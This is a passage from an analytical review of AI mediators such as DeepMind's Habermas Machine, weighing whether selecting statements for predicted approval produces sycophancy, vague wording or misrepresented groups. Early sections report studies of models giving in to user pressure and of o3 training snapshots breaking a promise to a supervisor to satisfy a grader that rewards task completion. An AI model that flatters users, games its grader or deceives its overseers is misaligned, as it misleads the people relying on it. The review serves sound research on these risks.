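Larger models seem less likely to give in to users after fine-tuning. In *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025) assigned models a side in a debate, then had a simulated user disagree repeatedly without giving reasons. When the base version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters started on its assigned side, it stayed there after the first objection 94% of the time. The version fine-tuned to follow instructions did so only 45% of the time. For the 70-billion-parameter models, the figures were 100% for the base version and 99% for the fine-tuned one.

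Larger models had a less clear advantage when users pressed a stereotype on them. The fine-tuned versions of the largest Llama and Qwen models still gave in to this pressure sooner than the base versions. Across the 17 models tested, those trained to reason at length were generally more resistant.

GPT-4o judged the replies in that study. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, reviewed methods for studying sycophancy and found that none of the studies in their sample measured how people perceive it. This matters for group statements because an automated grader might count a courteous opening line as flattery while participants see it as good manners.

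More reinforcement learning may cause a different problem, in which a model aims for whatever it believes its grader rewards. The grader here is the automated process that scores the model's output during training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3.

The researchers fine-tuned copies of an early and a late snapshot on invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and company leaders who want honesty. The other set swapped the two preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task that required it to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it could finish only by breaking that promise.

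The late snapshot broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. For the early snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late snapshot had already broken the promise about 87% of the time before reading any documents, so it was learning that the grader rewarded honesty that changed its behavior. Later snapshots also sided with the grader against users and developers more often on questions of coding style.

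Højmark and colleagues studied a single training run, mostly on short coding tasks, and the snapshots had not gone through safety training. The result doesn't show that o3 as released behaves this way, and it concerns an automated grader, not human approval. It is relevant to mediators because the current commercial models they might be built on have already had a great deal of reinforcement learning. If such a model can infer that drafts are chosen by predicted endorsement, it might write to raise that prediction, although this experiment didn't test that.

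### What carries over to a group mediator

A mediator gains less approval by taking sides when its audience is divided. In the quarrels that Cheng and colleagues studied, the other party never saw the advice, so their results probably overstate the risk that a group statement will take sides.

Targeting individuals is also harder, but not impossible. Williams and colleagues note that when a model has no information about its raters, it can only learn tricks that work on the average rater. A mediator's reward model has some information, because it reads each participant's opinion. Suppose that one of five participants is easily persuaded and a certain draft would raise that person's rating by two points. The draft's average rating would rise as long as the other four ratings fell by less than half a point each. But to exploit this, the reward model would have to recognize persuadable people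 from a short text about, say, speed limits.

The writing model also reads the opinions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. Written opinions may work somewhat like profiles, but the experiment used one profile at a time, while a mediator's prompt contains several conflicting opinions.

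Participants can check a statement against their own view, which is easier than judging an argument about an unfamiliar passage. But it is harder for them than for Wen's readers to check how the statement treats everyone else's views, because they may not have seen those views. Wen's readers had the source in front of them and still accepted most of the wrong answers after the model was trained.

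How far to trust the results also depends on who did the rating. The most alarming model behavior appeared in Williams's experiments, where the raters were simulated users. Studies with real people found milder effects: a modest preference for agreement and a tendency to accept well-argued errors. The DeepMind mediators learned from real participants' ratings, so the milder findings are a better guide to their behavior. Systems like Habermolt, where AI agents rank texts on people's behalf, are closer to the simulated case.

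The biggest difference is that Wen and Williams trained the writing model itself, whereas best-of-N selection leaves it unchanged. With 16 drafts to choose from, a behavior that appears in one draft in 10,000 would appear in at most one selected statement in 625. Selection is therefore unlikely to produce the stranger behaviors in Williams's experiments, because the starting model showed almost none of them. But ordinary drafts already contain mild flattery and vague phrasing, and Sharma's results show that selection alone can increase some forms of sycophancy.

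This protection would weaken if developers repeatedly retrained a mediator on the statements that people endorsed most. Williams and colleagues saw similar harmful behavior in early tests with a variant of expert iteration, which retrains models in this way.

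## Trials of AI mediators: what selecting for approval changed

In DeepMind's trials, approval influenced the mediator mainly through selection among drafts. Bakker and colleagues tested this effect most directly in 2022, when they compared a mediator that picks the best of 16 drafts with the same mediator showing a single draft. The better-known 2024 result, that people preferred the Habermas Machine's statements to those of human mediators, is less informative about selection because a person and a machine differ in many other ways.

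### With and without selection

For their main test, Bakker and colleagues recruited 530 people in the UK, in groups of five, to rate statements from four versions of the mediator. One was the full system, and another used the same fine-tuned writing model without selection. The other two were the original Chinchilla model with only a prompt, one with worked examples and one without. Participants rated every statement twice. Across all the evaluations, the researchers discarded the ratings of about 31% of participants because their two sets of ratings were too inconsistent.

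One version beat another in a group if the members agreed more with its statements on average. Excluding ties, the full system beat both prompted versions more than 70% of the time. Its lead over its own unselected drafts was much smaller. Bakker and colleagues describe that lead as similar to their 70-billion-parameter system's lead over a 1.4-billion-parameter one, a win rate of 59.4%, where 50% would mean no difference.

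They also fitted a regression that allowed for some participants and questions drawing higher ratings than others. Selection had an effect of β = 0.12 (p = 0.011), and fine-tuning on well-written statements had an effect of 0.40. These effects are in log-odds. If 60% of ratings were "somewhat agree" or better, an effect of 0.12 would raise that share to about 63%, and an effect of 0.40 would raise it to about 69%. So most of the full system's lead over the prompted models came from training on well-written statements.

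Selection mattered more on unfamiliar topics. In a second test, with 267 people and topics that neither model had been trained on, the effect of selection was 0.26 and the effect of fine-tuning was 0.35.

The results differ for unanimous support. Before writing their opinions, participants rated a one-sided claim such as "We should lower the speed limit on roads." In about half of the rounds, some agreed with the claim and others disagreed. The table covers only those divisive rounds.

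| Version of the mediator | Rounds with a unanimously supported statement | Statements less divisive than the original claim |
|---|---|---|
| Full system, with selection | 40.8% | 65.6% |
| Fine-tuned, no selection | 31.9% | 58.8% |
| Prompt with examples | 31.6% | 53.1% |
| Prompt only | 33.8% | 54.6% |

Here fine-tuning made almost no difference and selection added about nine percentage points. The 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly (35.4–46.2% with selection and 26.8–36.9% without), so the size of the gain is uncertain. But it makes sense that choosing among 16 drafts would sometimes find one that everybody can accept, even when better prose wouldn't win over a dissenter.

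The standard for "unanimous" was also fairly low. Each version had two statements per round, and only one had to win unanimous support. "Somewhat agree" counted as support, and the formula in the paper's appendix ignores neutral ratings. Both a real compromise and a text that commits to very little could meet this standard. Either could also be less divisive than the original claim, which was one-sided by design. Even the prompt-only model's statements were less divisive than that claim more than half of the time.

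Bakker and colleagues then compared the system with people's own writing. Participants in groups of four rated three of its statements along with the anonymous opinions of the other three members. In 65% of cases, a participant's favorite machine statement scored higher than their favorite opinion. On unfamiliar topics the figure was 59.5%. This is a weak test of mediation because participants had been asked to write their own views and weren't trying to win agreement. Its advantage over the main test was that participants could read what the others thought before judging a text meant to represent all of them. They still usually preferred the machine's text, though nobody asked them whether it was accurate.

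### Two selected statements

The averages don't show what kind of text won, but the paper includes some of the winning texts. One group was asked whether to ban smoking in the home. One of the four participants wanted a ban. The other three opposed one, although one of them wrote that smoking should be banned around children, and another that it was especially important not to smoke near them.

The selected statement said that smoking should be banned in public places but not in the home, because the home is a private space. Participants rated it 5, 7, 3 and 7, an average of 5.5. The version without selection proposed a ban in homes where children are present, and they rated it 4, 6, 2 and 4, an average of 4.

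The winning statement answers the question plainly, and most of the group liked it. But it reads as the whole group's view, and it mentions neither the person who wanted a ban nor anyone's concern about children. Policy alone doesn't easily explain the ratings. The participant who had written that smoking should be banned around children gave a neutral 4 to the statement that proposed this and a 7 to the one that left it out. The supporter of a full ban liked the partial ban even less than no ban. Perhaps the wording put them off, or the winner's call for a ban in public places appealed to them.

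The researchers drew a second example at random from the divisive questions in a later experiment. The question was whether the government should subsidize house prices. The selected statement opens with "We believe" and then repeats one participant's opinion almost word for word, including the sentence "I wouldn't want this to be seen as a handout to the idle." It leaves out the views of another member of the group, who opposed any subsidy, and a third, who said it should depend on the budget.

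The paper doesn't print the group's ratings for this statement, so it may have been unpopular, but the reward model scored it above the other drafts. Three of the five participants had supported subsidies, two of them with conditions much like the copied ones, so one person's well-argued opinion could plausibly score well with several people. The statement reports one person's opinion accurately but misrepresents the group by attributing it to all five. This failure involves no vagueness or flattery, and it need not involve persuasion.

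### Leaving people's opinions out

A mediator could win high ratings with statements that almost anybody would like, whatever the group had written. Bakker and colleagues tested for this by secretly leaving out one or two of a group's five opinions when the system wrote some of the statements. All five people still rated the result, and nobody knew whose opinion was missing.

The people a statement ignored agreed with it less than the people it drew on, which suggests that the statements were not pleasing in a purely generic way. For each statement, the researchers compared the median agreement of the two groups, and the average difference was the 0.47 points mentioned earlier. The difference in quality ratings was only 0.10 points, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.05 to 0.25, so it may have been zero. A test comparing the two differences gave p = 0.0036.

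This rules out the strongest version of the charge, that the system produces pleasant political prose in which the opinions hardly matter. It also eases the worry that participants treat quality and agreement as the same thing. People who had been left out agreed less with a statement but rated its writing about the same, so they must have distinguished the two questions to some extent. Bakker and colleagues had raised that worry partly because confusing the two could give confident or authoritative writers more influence over the result, and the test doesn't address that.

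When people disagree, being left out probably matters more than the 0.47-point gap indicates. In about half of the rounds, everyone had been on the same side of the original claim, and a statement built from four similar opinions will usually suit a fifth person who shares them.

However, the test can't show how much of the ratings comes from pleasantness, because it only measures the difference between two sets of people who read the same text. Praise for the whole group, or a reassuring tone, would raise both sets of ratings equally and leave the difference unchanged. If a compliment added half a point to everybody's agreement, the gap would still be 0.47 points.

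The test would also miss a statement that copies one member's opinion. That member would count as included and would presumably agree strongly, which would widen the gap. The test can't detect persuasion either, because all the ratings came after reading.

The gap may not come from selecting for approval. The writing model reads the opinions before any selection takes place, so its drafts might already suit the included participants better. The paper reports the gap only for the full system. The same figure for unselected drafts would have shown whether selection makes statements more or less tailored to a group.

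### The Habermas Machine and human mediators

Tessler and colleagues' 2024 study was larger, with 5,734 participants in total. According to its abstract, participants preferred the machine's statements to those by human mediators and rated them as more informative, clear and unbiased. The preference was modest, with people choosing the machine's statement 56% of the time, according to the Positive News article *AI mediation tool could help people find common ground*. That corresponds to a lead of about a quarter of a point on the Bradley–Terry scale that the reward model uses.

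The human mediators were ordinary participants with no training in mediation. Data Phoenix's *DeepMind researchers trained an AI to see if it could mediate discussions* describes groups of six in which the researchers picked one member at random to write the group statement. These members needed several minutes for a task that the machine finished in seconds. The result therefore shows that the machine writes more acceptable statements than an ordinary person does at short notice. It is still unknown how the machine compares with an experienced facilitator, who might ask the participants what they meant.

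The machine also had an advantage that has little to do with understanding the group. It could write many drafts and keep only the most promising, whereas a human mediator had no model to predict how the others would vote. This advantage, fluent writing and a better grasp of the opinions may each account for part of the 56%. The higher ratings for being "unbiased" don't show how much each contributed, because participants judged how fair a text seemed, not how accurately it reported the other opinions.

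The researchers removed parts of the system to find out which ones mattered. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues write that the simulated election, including the reward model's predictions, contributed most to the high endorsement. In 2022, by contrast, fine-tuning the writing model had contributed more to agreement than selection had.

Several changes could explain the difference. The Habermas Machine's reward model learned from people's rankings, which force a choice between similar statements, and the new voting rule may also have helped. The finding makes the worry about selecting for approval more pressing for the newer system, because the component that predicts approval contributed most to its performance.

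The election selects for predicted endorsement, and the researchers also measured success by endorsement, so the ablation (the removal of parts of the system) does not prove that the election improves representation. Both the people who supplied the training data and the trial participants were mostly UK residents from online research platforms. If the people who supplied the data overly favored compliments or a reassuring tone, the reward model could have learned that preference, and the trial participants would probably have shared it. The selected statements would then win because they flattered or reassured people, and the researchers would have counted this as a success.

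The machine's training sample included too few people over 65. The researchers later repeated the study as a virtual citizens' assembly, with a sample that matched the UK population demographically, and the machine performed about equally well. This reduces the concern about who took part, but people in a representative sample can share a taste for pleasant writing, as they can in a convenience sample.

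### A small model that knew what people liked

Tessler and colleagues also tested whether a general-purpose model could replace the reward model. They gave Gemini 1.5 Pro, a leading Google model at the time, a question and a participant's opinion, and asked it to predict how that person would rank the candidate statements. It did better than chance but worse than the fine-tuned reward model, which was far smaller and based on the older Chinchilla. According to the 2026 paper, this was mainly because the smaller model had been trained on human preferences for this task.

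The reward model's advantage over Gemini may come partly from having learned participants' tastes in length, tone and style. A more reassuring explanation is that it learned, from thousands of real cases, the hard task of predicting from a short paragraph what a person will accept. But Gemini could presumably interpret the opinions well enough. It lacked training on how participants rank these statements, and those rankings reflect their tastes as well as the link between their opinions and their choices.

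In the 2022 study, Bakker and colleagues compared their reward model with six simple rules for guessing which of two statements a participant would prefer. One rule always chose the longer statement, and the others chose the statement that shared more words or phrases with the participant's opinion. The reward model predicted preferences better than all six, so it had learned more than a preference for long texts or familiar words. None of the rules measured praise, confidence or a conciliatory tone, so the comparison doesn't show whether the model had learned to favor those too.

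Gemini 1.5 Pro dates from 2024, and current models, which are much more capable, might predict rankings at least as well as the small model did. That would make a mediator cheaper to build, because developers would no longer have to collect thousands of ratings. Developers could also prompt a general model to judge something other than approval, such as whether a statement reports an opinion correctly, which a reward model trained only on preferences cannot do.

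### Is endorsement the right measure?

Some critics object to the measure itself. One is Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology and wrote *Computation and Deliberation*, a 2024 post on the blog of the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*. He accepts the study's statistics but denies that it measured deliberation. Its participants never spoke to each other, and he doesn't consider an exchange between isolated people and a machine to be deliberation. He also thinks disagreement and emotional reactions are useful because they help people understand each other's values.

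Sætra's main complaint is that the researchers recorded agreement and endorsement, but not whether participants came to respect, trust or understand the people they disagreed with. Without such measures, he argues, nobody can tell whether the machine brought a group together or produced "a linguistic compromise" that left the underlying tensions in place, which he calls an illusion of consensus. He adds that people who see a machine as neutral may examine its statements less critically, so its high ratings for being unbiased could be a risk as well as a strength.

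Others have made related arguments from political theory. Palomo Hernández's *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025) examines the idea of democracy built into the Habermas Machine. According to the summary in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), it argues that choosing what to optimize, what data to train on and how to combine preferences already involves a view of what deliberation is for. The 2026 paper also reports Volpe's objection that Habermas himself did not want deliberation to be organized around reaching consensus. It concludes that endorsement is not enough, and that participants must also be able to trace how a text uses their contributions, contest it and change it.

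That last demand is the most relevant to faithful representation. Respect and trust are worth measuring, but a group could gain both and still sign a misleading statement. If participants could have traced each sentence back to the opinions behind it, the member who opposed housing subsidies would quickly have noticed that "we" did not include them.

Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2025) responded in a paper for the Knight Institute at Columbia University, which appeared again in 2026. They concede that digital mediation may struggle to create trust, empathy and reciprocity, and that a policy people support in principle may fail in practice if they don't trust each other. They also say that they deliberately set aside the quality of the information behind people's opinions to concentrate on combining those opinions fairly.

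Their defense is that separation has benefits too. People who don't meet may be more honest because they needn't worry about being judged. Personal contact could also be essential for ending a conflict but less important for agreeing on the wording of a document. They think experiments are needed to find out whether a good proposal requires contact, and whether people will stand by a proposal made without it. They add that decisions affect many people who never get a seat in a small assembly, and that a system able to handle large groups could include more of them.

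As evidence, Tessler and colleagues cite surveys from the 2024 study in which participants often said that they had learned about other viewpoints and liked the process, and usually felt that they had influenced the outcome. This partly answers Sætra, who wanted to know, among other things, whether people learn about opposing views. But these are again reports of how the process felt. Someone may believe that they influenced a statement because it contains a phrase like their own, even if the statement reverses their conclusion.

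The comparison with human mediators doesn't resolve the dispute either. The human mediators also produced written statements, so the trial did not compare an AI mediator with a conversation around a table, or test Sætra's claim that such a conversation does more for democracy.

The researchers take the term "common ground" from linguistics, where it refers to propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation without necessarily believing them deeply. On this account, the machine's statements are proposals for further discussion rather than binding decisions, which is a sensible aim for a mediator. But the trial asked participants whether they personally agreed, and a rating of 6 out of 7 could mean "this is what I think" or "I can work with this." The difference may not matter much to someone planning the next round of talks, but it matters a great deal if a government receives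 the statement as a report of what the public believes. Telling the two answers apart would have required a separate question about accuracy.

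## Measurements of wording: do vague statements win more support?

People who build systems for finding common ground often expect approval to favor vague wording, as Li and colleagues do for notes on X. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) raise the same worry in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, after a project with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders from April to July 2024. Participants answered questions in writing and voted on one another's answers. An algorithm picked answers with support among Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza. A language model turned these into short statements, reviewers from all sides checked them, and everyone voted again.

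At least 84% of every group agreed with each of the ten resulting joint statements. But Konya and colleagues warn that people on different sides agree more easily on "anodyne or abstract statements" than on specific ones. Choosing statements by agreement alone may therefore favor ones too general to be useful, for example as the basis of a peace deal.

The participants' own votes are weak evidence of this. Five of the statements were messages to people in the region. Of these, recognizing both peoples' right of self-determination had the most agreement (at least 96% in every group), and demanding an end to occupation and settlement expansion had the least. But when participants ranked the five messages, ending the occupation came second and self-determination fourth. The other five statements were demands to world leaders, and agreement with them ranged only from 90% to 94%. Participants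 ranked one of these, an immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages, far ahead of the rest, although it had almost the same level of agreement as a call to recognize both sides' trauma. The statements differ in subject as well as in how specific they are, so the votes can't show that vagueness itself raised agreement.

Tessler and colleagues found the Habermas Machine's statements informative in groups of up to five, but they doubt that this would hold for much larger and more diverse groups, where they warn of "short, bland statements". The effect of group size probably depends on the rule for choosing a statement. Suppose each person has a 90% chance of accepting some specific commitment, independently of the others. Five people will all accept it 59% of the time, but fifty people will all accept it only 0.5% of the time. A rule that favors unanimous support would therefore remove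 more commitments as the group grows, while an average or a majority vote wouldn't, because the expected share who accept is 90% in a group of any size.

### Vague candidates in elections

Candidates for office also need approval from people who disagree, and political scientists have long asked whether vagueness helps them. The best-known theory, from Shepsle's *The Strategy of Ambiguity* (1972), treats a vague platform as a lottery over the policies it might turn out to mean.

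Suppose a voter wants a speed limit of 20 mph. One candidate promises 30 mph. Another promises "a sensible limit", which the voter thinks is equally likely to mean 20, 30 or 40 mph. Both candidates offer 30 mph on average, so the voter's choice depends on how they feel about risk. If their dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance from 20, it is 100 for the precise promise and averages 167 for the vague one, so they choose the precise candidate. If it grows with the square root of the distance, the figures are about 3.2 and 2.5, so they choose the vague one. Vagueness therefore attracts people who would rather gamble on getting exactly what they want. It can't attract a voter whose ideal policy the precise candidate already offers.

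Another possible reason is optimism. *The Electoral Implications of Candidate Ambiguity* (Tomz and Van Houweling, 2009) suggests that voters may assume a vague candidate's view is closer to their own than the candidate's words justify. Most people who worry about vague group statements probably have this in mind, since each participant could read their own opinion into the text.

In a 2007 survey, Tomz and Van Houweling asked 1,001 American adults to choose between pairs of invented candidates. One candidate took an exact position on a seven-step scale of government services. The other gave only a range, for example by promising to increase services without saying by how much. The table shows how often people chose the vague candidate.

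| Situation | Candidates without party labels | Candidates with party labels |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all situations | 50% | 50% |
| Average of ties | 48% | 56% |
| Tie: the exact position is the middle of the vague range | 32% | 50% |
| Tie: the candidates are equally far from the voter, on opposite sides | 64% | 62% |

A candidate's position mattered far more to voters than how precisely the candidate stated it. Without party labels, voters chose the vague candidate 4% of the time when the precise candidate's position was much closer to their own, and 94% of the time when the vague candidate's position was much closer.

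The most relevant row for a mediator is the tie in which both candidates share a midpoint, because it resembles a choice between a specific proposal and a vaguer version of it. Vagueness was clearly unpopular in that case when the candidates had no party labels. Tomz and Van Houweling suspect that people took the description as a criticism, since vagueness was the only visible difference between the candidates.

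A German replication, *Vote choice under certainty, risk, and uncertainty* (Tiemann, 2025), supports that suspicion. Among its 1,593 voters, 51.4% chose the vague party when the two parties shared a midpoint, and 49.5% did when the parties were placed at random. But voters turned away from a party when the survey gave no exact range and said that the party avoided clear positions or was internally divided. Those descriptions also made the party look evasive or chaotic, so it's hard to tell how much of the reaction was to the missing information. Readers of a vague group statement don't get a range either, although they have less reason to suspect anyone of evasion.

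In these experiments, vagueness mostly did not harm candidates, but it did not reliably help them. The experiments also looked at one voter's choice at a time, whereas the claim about mediators is that a vague text can win over people on opposite sides at once. Testing that claim requires a way to measure how vague real texts are.

### Measuring vagueness by its consequences

Konya and colleagues called for an automated measure of how concrete a statement is. Three members of that team later co-wrote *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026), which presents such a measure, called DELTA. It scores a text as vaguer when people disagree more about what the text means in practice.

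The method needs a set of concrete cases and a varied group of raters. Each rater judges whether the text permits each case. If x is the average verdict, from 0 (everyone says no) to 1 (everyone says yes), the disagreement on that case is

4 × x × (1 − x).

Two randomly chosen verdicts conflict with probability 2 × x × (1 − x). This is at most one half, so the formula doubles it to give a scale from 0 to 1. The DELTA score is the average of these values over all cases.

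For example, ten raters could judge two of the invented texts about speed limits. One is the vague text, "Speed limits should suit the road and the people who live beside it." The other is the compromise, a 20 mph limit in built-up areas with no other change. The verdicts below are also invented.

| Case | Vague text: raters saying yes | Disagreement | Compromise: raters saying yes | Disagreement |
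|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mph outside a town school | 9 of 10 | 0.36 | 10 of 10 | 0 |
| 20 mph throughout a town | 5 of 10 | 1 | 10 of 10 | 0 |
| 80 mph on motorways | 6 of 10 | 0.96 | 1 of 10 | 0.36 |
| DELTA score | | 0.77 | | 0.12 |

Raters judge what a text allows, not whether they like it, so a text that everyone hates can still score zero. The scores also depend on the cases and raters, so they can rank only texts that went through the same test.

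Each rater answers whether the text permits the case and whether it prohibits it. Dong and colleagues average the two answers because a text may do neither. For example, a rule that students "cannot use AI for their homework" doesn't clearly cover a student who uses AI to quiz herself. A rater who answers no to both questions counts as 0.5, and if all raters do so, the case gets the maximum score of 1. A text can therefore score high either by not addressing an issue or by dividing its readers. That suits group statements, since leaving out a disputed point also leaves open what the group supports.

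### How well the measure works

Human raters are slow and expensive, so Dong and colleagues mostly used simulated ones. GPT-5 read the texts in pairs and generated actions that one text would allow and the other would forbid. It also wrote descriptions of 30 people with opposing interests. A cheaper model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then simulated each person's verdict on every combination of text and action.

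To check the simulated scores, the researchers wrote 20 university policies on speech, ranging from "The university affirms its commitment to truth" to a ban on inciting imminent lawless action. The cases were 20 real campus controversies. Thirty Americans, split equally among Republicans, Democrats and independents, judged each policy. The rank correlation between the simulated and human scores was 0.48, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship.

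That agreement is only moderate, and it was measured on one subject, with policies the researchers chose to cover both extremes. Statements by one mediator on one question are more alike and probably harder to rank. Dong and colleagues had no human scores for the Pol.is or Habermas Machine texts. The simulated people also didn't always suit the question. Those used for a British question about prison numbers included a Michigan homeowner worried about her property tax.

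Simpler methods did worse. Dong and colleagues asked language models to rate each policy's ambiguity from 1 to 7, but these ratings were only weakly related to the human scores. Asking the models to imagine how much people would disagree about the policy also worked poorly. A dictionary measure of how concrete the words were had almost no relationship with the human scores.

The researchers then built a harder test from the 1999 Australian referendum on becoming a republic. It had ten texts that sounded vague but led to the same verdicts, and ten that sounded precise but divided people. DELTA separated the two groups correctly, while the models' direct ratings were in nearly the reverse order. Dong and colleagues designed this test to show where direct ratings go wrong, and they admit that somebody could design another that DELTA would fail.

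A text can easily sound more precise than it is. One of their examples requires new commercial developments to "achieve net-zero carbon emissions from the date of completion", but environmentalists and property developers could still disagree about whether buying carbon offsets counts. If the team building a mediator just asked a language model to reject vague drafts, the model might judge drafts by their tone and accept ones that sound precise but commit nobody to anything.

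### What happened to support

Dong and colleagues expected vague texts to win broader support by postponing disagreements about details. They first looked for this in four public conversations on Pol.is, one about regulating Uber in Taiwan and three from an Austrian citizens' assembly on climate policy. Pol.is sorts participants into two groups by how they vote. The researchers defined a statement's bridging score as the agreement rate in the group that agreed less. If 80% of one group and 55% of the other agree, the score is 55%.

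None of the four conversations showed a stable positive link between ambiguity and bridging. In three, the correlation was around zero once enough people from both groups had voted on each statement. In the Austrian conversation about energy, more ambiguous statements tended to get slightly less support across the divide, but Dong and colleagues treat that result as only suggestive.

This result is less decisive because the simulated scores are noisy. If they correlate at 0.48 with what human raters would say, and their errors are unrelated to support, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as only about 0.14. Each conversation had between 63 and 133 statements with enough votes, too few to distinguish 0.14 from zero reliably. The data therefore count against a strong general advantage for vague texts but do not rule out a modest one.

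The second test used the Habermas Machine's statements from the virtual citizens' assembly that Tessler and colleagues ran in 2023. Dong and colleagues scored 612 winning statements about eight questions, such as whether to raise the minimum wage. They then looked only at groups in which some people had supported the proposal and others had opposed it, which left 1,706 individual ratings.

The share of "strongly agree" ratings fell as statements became more ambiguous. "Slightly agree" and neutral ratings together rose by about the same amount, while the share of people who disagreed hardly changed. Vagueness seems to have made some supporters less enthusiastic without winning over opponents.

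Nobody assigned groups to vague or specific statements at random, so any link between vagueness and support could have another cause. For example, a group with irreconcilable views might get a vaguer statement and also like any statement less. Length and tone could also affect support. Some statements contained stray text, which the researchers removed before scoring. In one case, it was praise for how well the group had worked together.

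### Why the scoring rule matters

If vagueness turns strong agreement into mild agreement, its effect on a mediator's score depends on how the system counts mild agreement. Suppose five people rate a specific statement 7, 7, 6, 6 and 3, and all give a vague one a 5. The specific statement has the higher average, 5.8 against 5. But if the score is the share of people who at least somewhat agree (5 or higher), the vague statement scores higher, 100% against 80%.

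The shift that Dong and colleagues found would affect the two rules differently. Suppose vaguer wording moves 10% of all ratings down from "strongly agree" (7), half of them to 5 and half to 4. The average drops by a quarter of a point. The share who at least somewhat agree drops by only five percentage points, because a fall from 7 to 5 doesn't change it. If the vaguer wording also won over a few opponents, it could easily raise that share overall.

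The 2022 mediator averaged predicted scores, which gave it some protection against statements that win only lukewarm support. The Habermas Machine's election also offers some protection, because a person who would rate one statement 7 and another 5 ranks the first one higher. In the example with five people, four would prefer the specific statement, so it would win. Konya and colleagues, by contrast, counted "agree" and "strongly agree" alike and took the lowest share in any group. The 2022 study's measure of unanimous support was similar, so it can't show how enthusiastic the agreement was.

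A threshold does not automatically make vague texts win, because they still have to get people to agree. Pol.is records only whether people agree, disagree or pass, so a vague statement is not penalized there when its supporters agree only weakly. Even so, vague statements had no clear advantage in the four conversations. Designers could also raise the threshold. If only ratings of 6 and 7 counted, the vague statement in the example would score zero.

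### Stronger pressure and larger groups

The Habermas Machine only chose among existing drafts, so its statements are a mild test of how selecting for approval affects wording. Dong and colleagues compared winning statements only with other winners. To test whether selection favors vagueness, researchers would have to compare winners with losing drafts. Part of that comparison is already possible, because the public data include losing statements that participants rated.

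An experiment with human writers gives some idea of what stronger pressure might do. In *Agora* (Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026), 44 students drafted policies on the minimum wage and on whether companies should favor domestic job applicants. GPT-4.1 predicted how much each of 90 previously interviewed people would support each draft. The students could revise as often as they liked, and those with the most support won a $50 bonus. Some students could listen to the interviewees explain their views, while the rest saw only the predicted levels of support.

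Two students worked out for themselves that vague statements might win more support. One, who had no access to the explanations, described adding "more and more words that kind of mask the meaning". The other, who had access, concluded that "the less you say, it seems better."

Yet the two groups reached about the same predicted support, 70–75%, after starting near 50%. On a 0–3 specificity scale, the students without explanations averaged 1.57 and the others 1.68, a difference that could easily be chance. The clear difference was in how often the policies acknowledged more than one point of view, which averaged 0.31 without explanations and 0.59 with them on a 0–1 scale.

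So students could raise predicted support just as much while taking less notice of the people who disagreed. Similarly, the two selected statements from the 2022 study took definite positions but left out dissenting members. A mediator could therefore pass every test for vagueness and still overlook people who disagree. But the student study was small and measured support only through a model's predictions. Every student was also trying to raise the score, so the study can't show how specific their policies would have been without that incentive.

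There is still no comparable evidence for very large groups. Tessler and colleagues suggest splitting them up. A thousand residents could form 100 tables of ten, each with its own group statement. The mediator would then look for agreement within clusters of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. Participants could inspect the statements at every level, which would make errors easier to find.

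This might also keep the first statements specific, because each would have to satisfy only ten people. But later rounds would combine statements that were already compromises, and a commitment dropped at one table might never be restored. If the mediator chose the text by approval in each round, a slight preference for vague wording could build up over the three rounds. Scoring the statements from all three rounds against the same cases would show whether that happens.

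## Studies of opinion change: does the mediator move people toward its text?

Researchers can't tell from endorsement ratings whether a group statement matched participants' opinions or changed them, so they have to measure those opinions before and after mediation. Tessler and colleagues did this in the 2024 trial of the Habermas Machine and found that groups ended less divided than they began.

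### How opinions moved in the trial

Each session took about an hour and covered three questions. Before the first question and after the last, participants rated how strongly they agreed with a one-sided claim on each question, such as "Taxes are too high." The researchers calculated a group agreement score, the percentage of members on the larger side minus the percentage on the smaller side. A group split three to two scores 20, and a group split four to one scores 60.

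The score rose modestly, by about 9, 9 and 6 points in the three main samples, which had 1,692 participants in total. In a group of five where everyone takes a side, one person switching to the majority adds 40 points, so an average rise of 8 points is equivalent to one switch in every five discussions, or one participant in 25. The share of groups with everyone on the same side rose more noticeably, from 22.8% to 38.6% in the first sample.

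Participants reported more movement than that, saying their view had moved closer to the group's in 30.1% of rounds and had not changed in 60.3%. Both results can be true because people can move closer to the group without changing sides.

Most of the net movement was toward the majority. About 77% of rounds began with some disagreement. The larger side grew in 29–32% of rounds and the smaller side in 20–26%. Careless or inconsistent answers would tend to shrink the initial majorities, because some were majorities only by chance. The drift toward the majority is therefore probably real.

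For comparison, another 372 people read and rated one another's opinions instead of group statements. Their group agreement didn't change (−0.5 points, p = 0.64), and the difference from the mediated groups was statistically significant (p = 0.006). Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, found that people who only retook a survey, without reading or discussing anything in between, ended up closer together. But answering the same questions twice is unlikely to be the only reason the mediated groups converged, because the comparison group also answered twice and did not converge.

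However, the researchers recruited these people separately, which weakens the comparison. This group's session also had no critique phase, so the mediated participants wrote more about each question. The extra thinking may have changed some of their views, regardless of what the machine wrote.

### Was it the machine's text?

Human mediators may have had a similar effect. In an exploratory analysis, Tessler and colleagues found that opinions also converged in rounds where the human mediator's statement beat the machine's. They suggest that the procedure may bring people together, whoever writes the statement.

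This evidence is weaker than it looks. Participants saw both statements in every round, so they had read the machine's text even when they preferred the human one. The human mediators were also writing for approval, since they earned a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. The result suggests that opinions can converge without a machine, but convergence could still require a text written to win approval.

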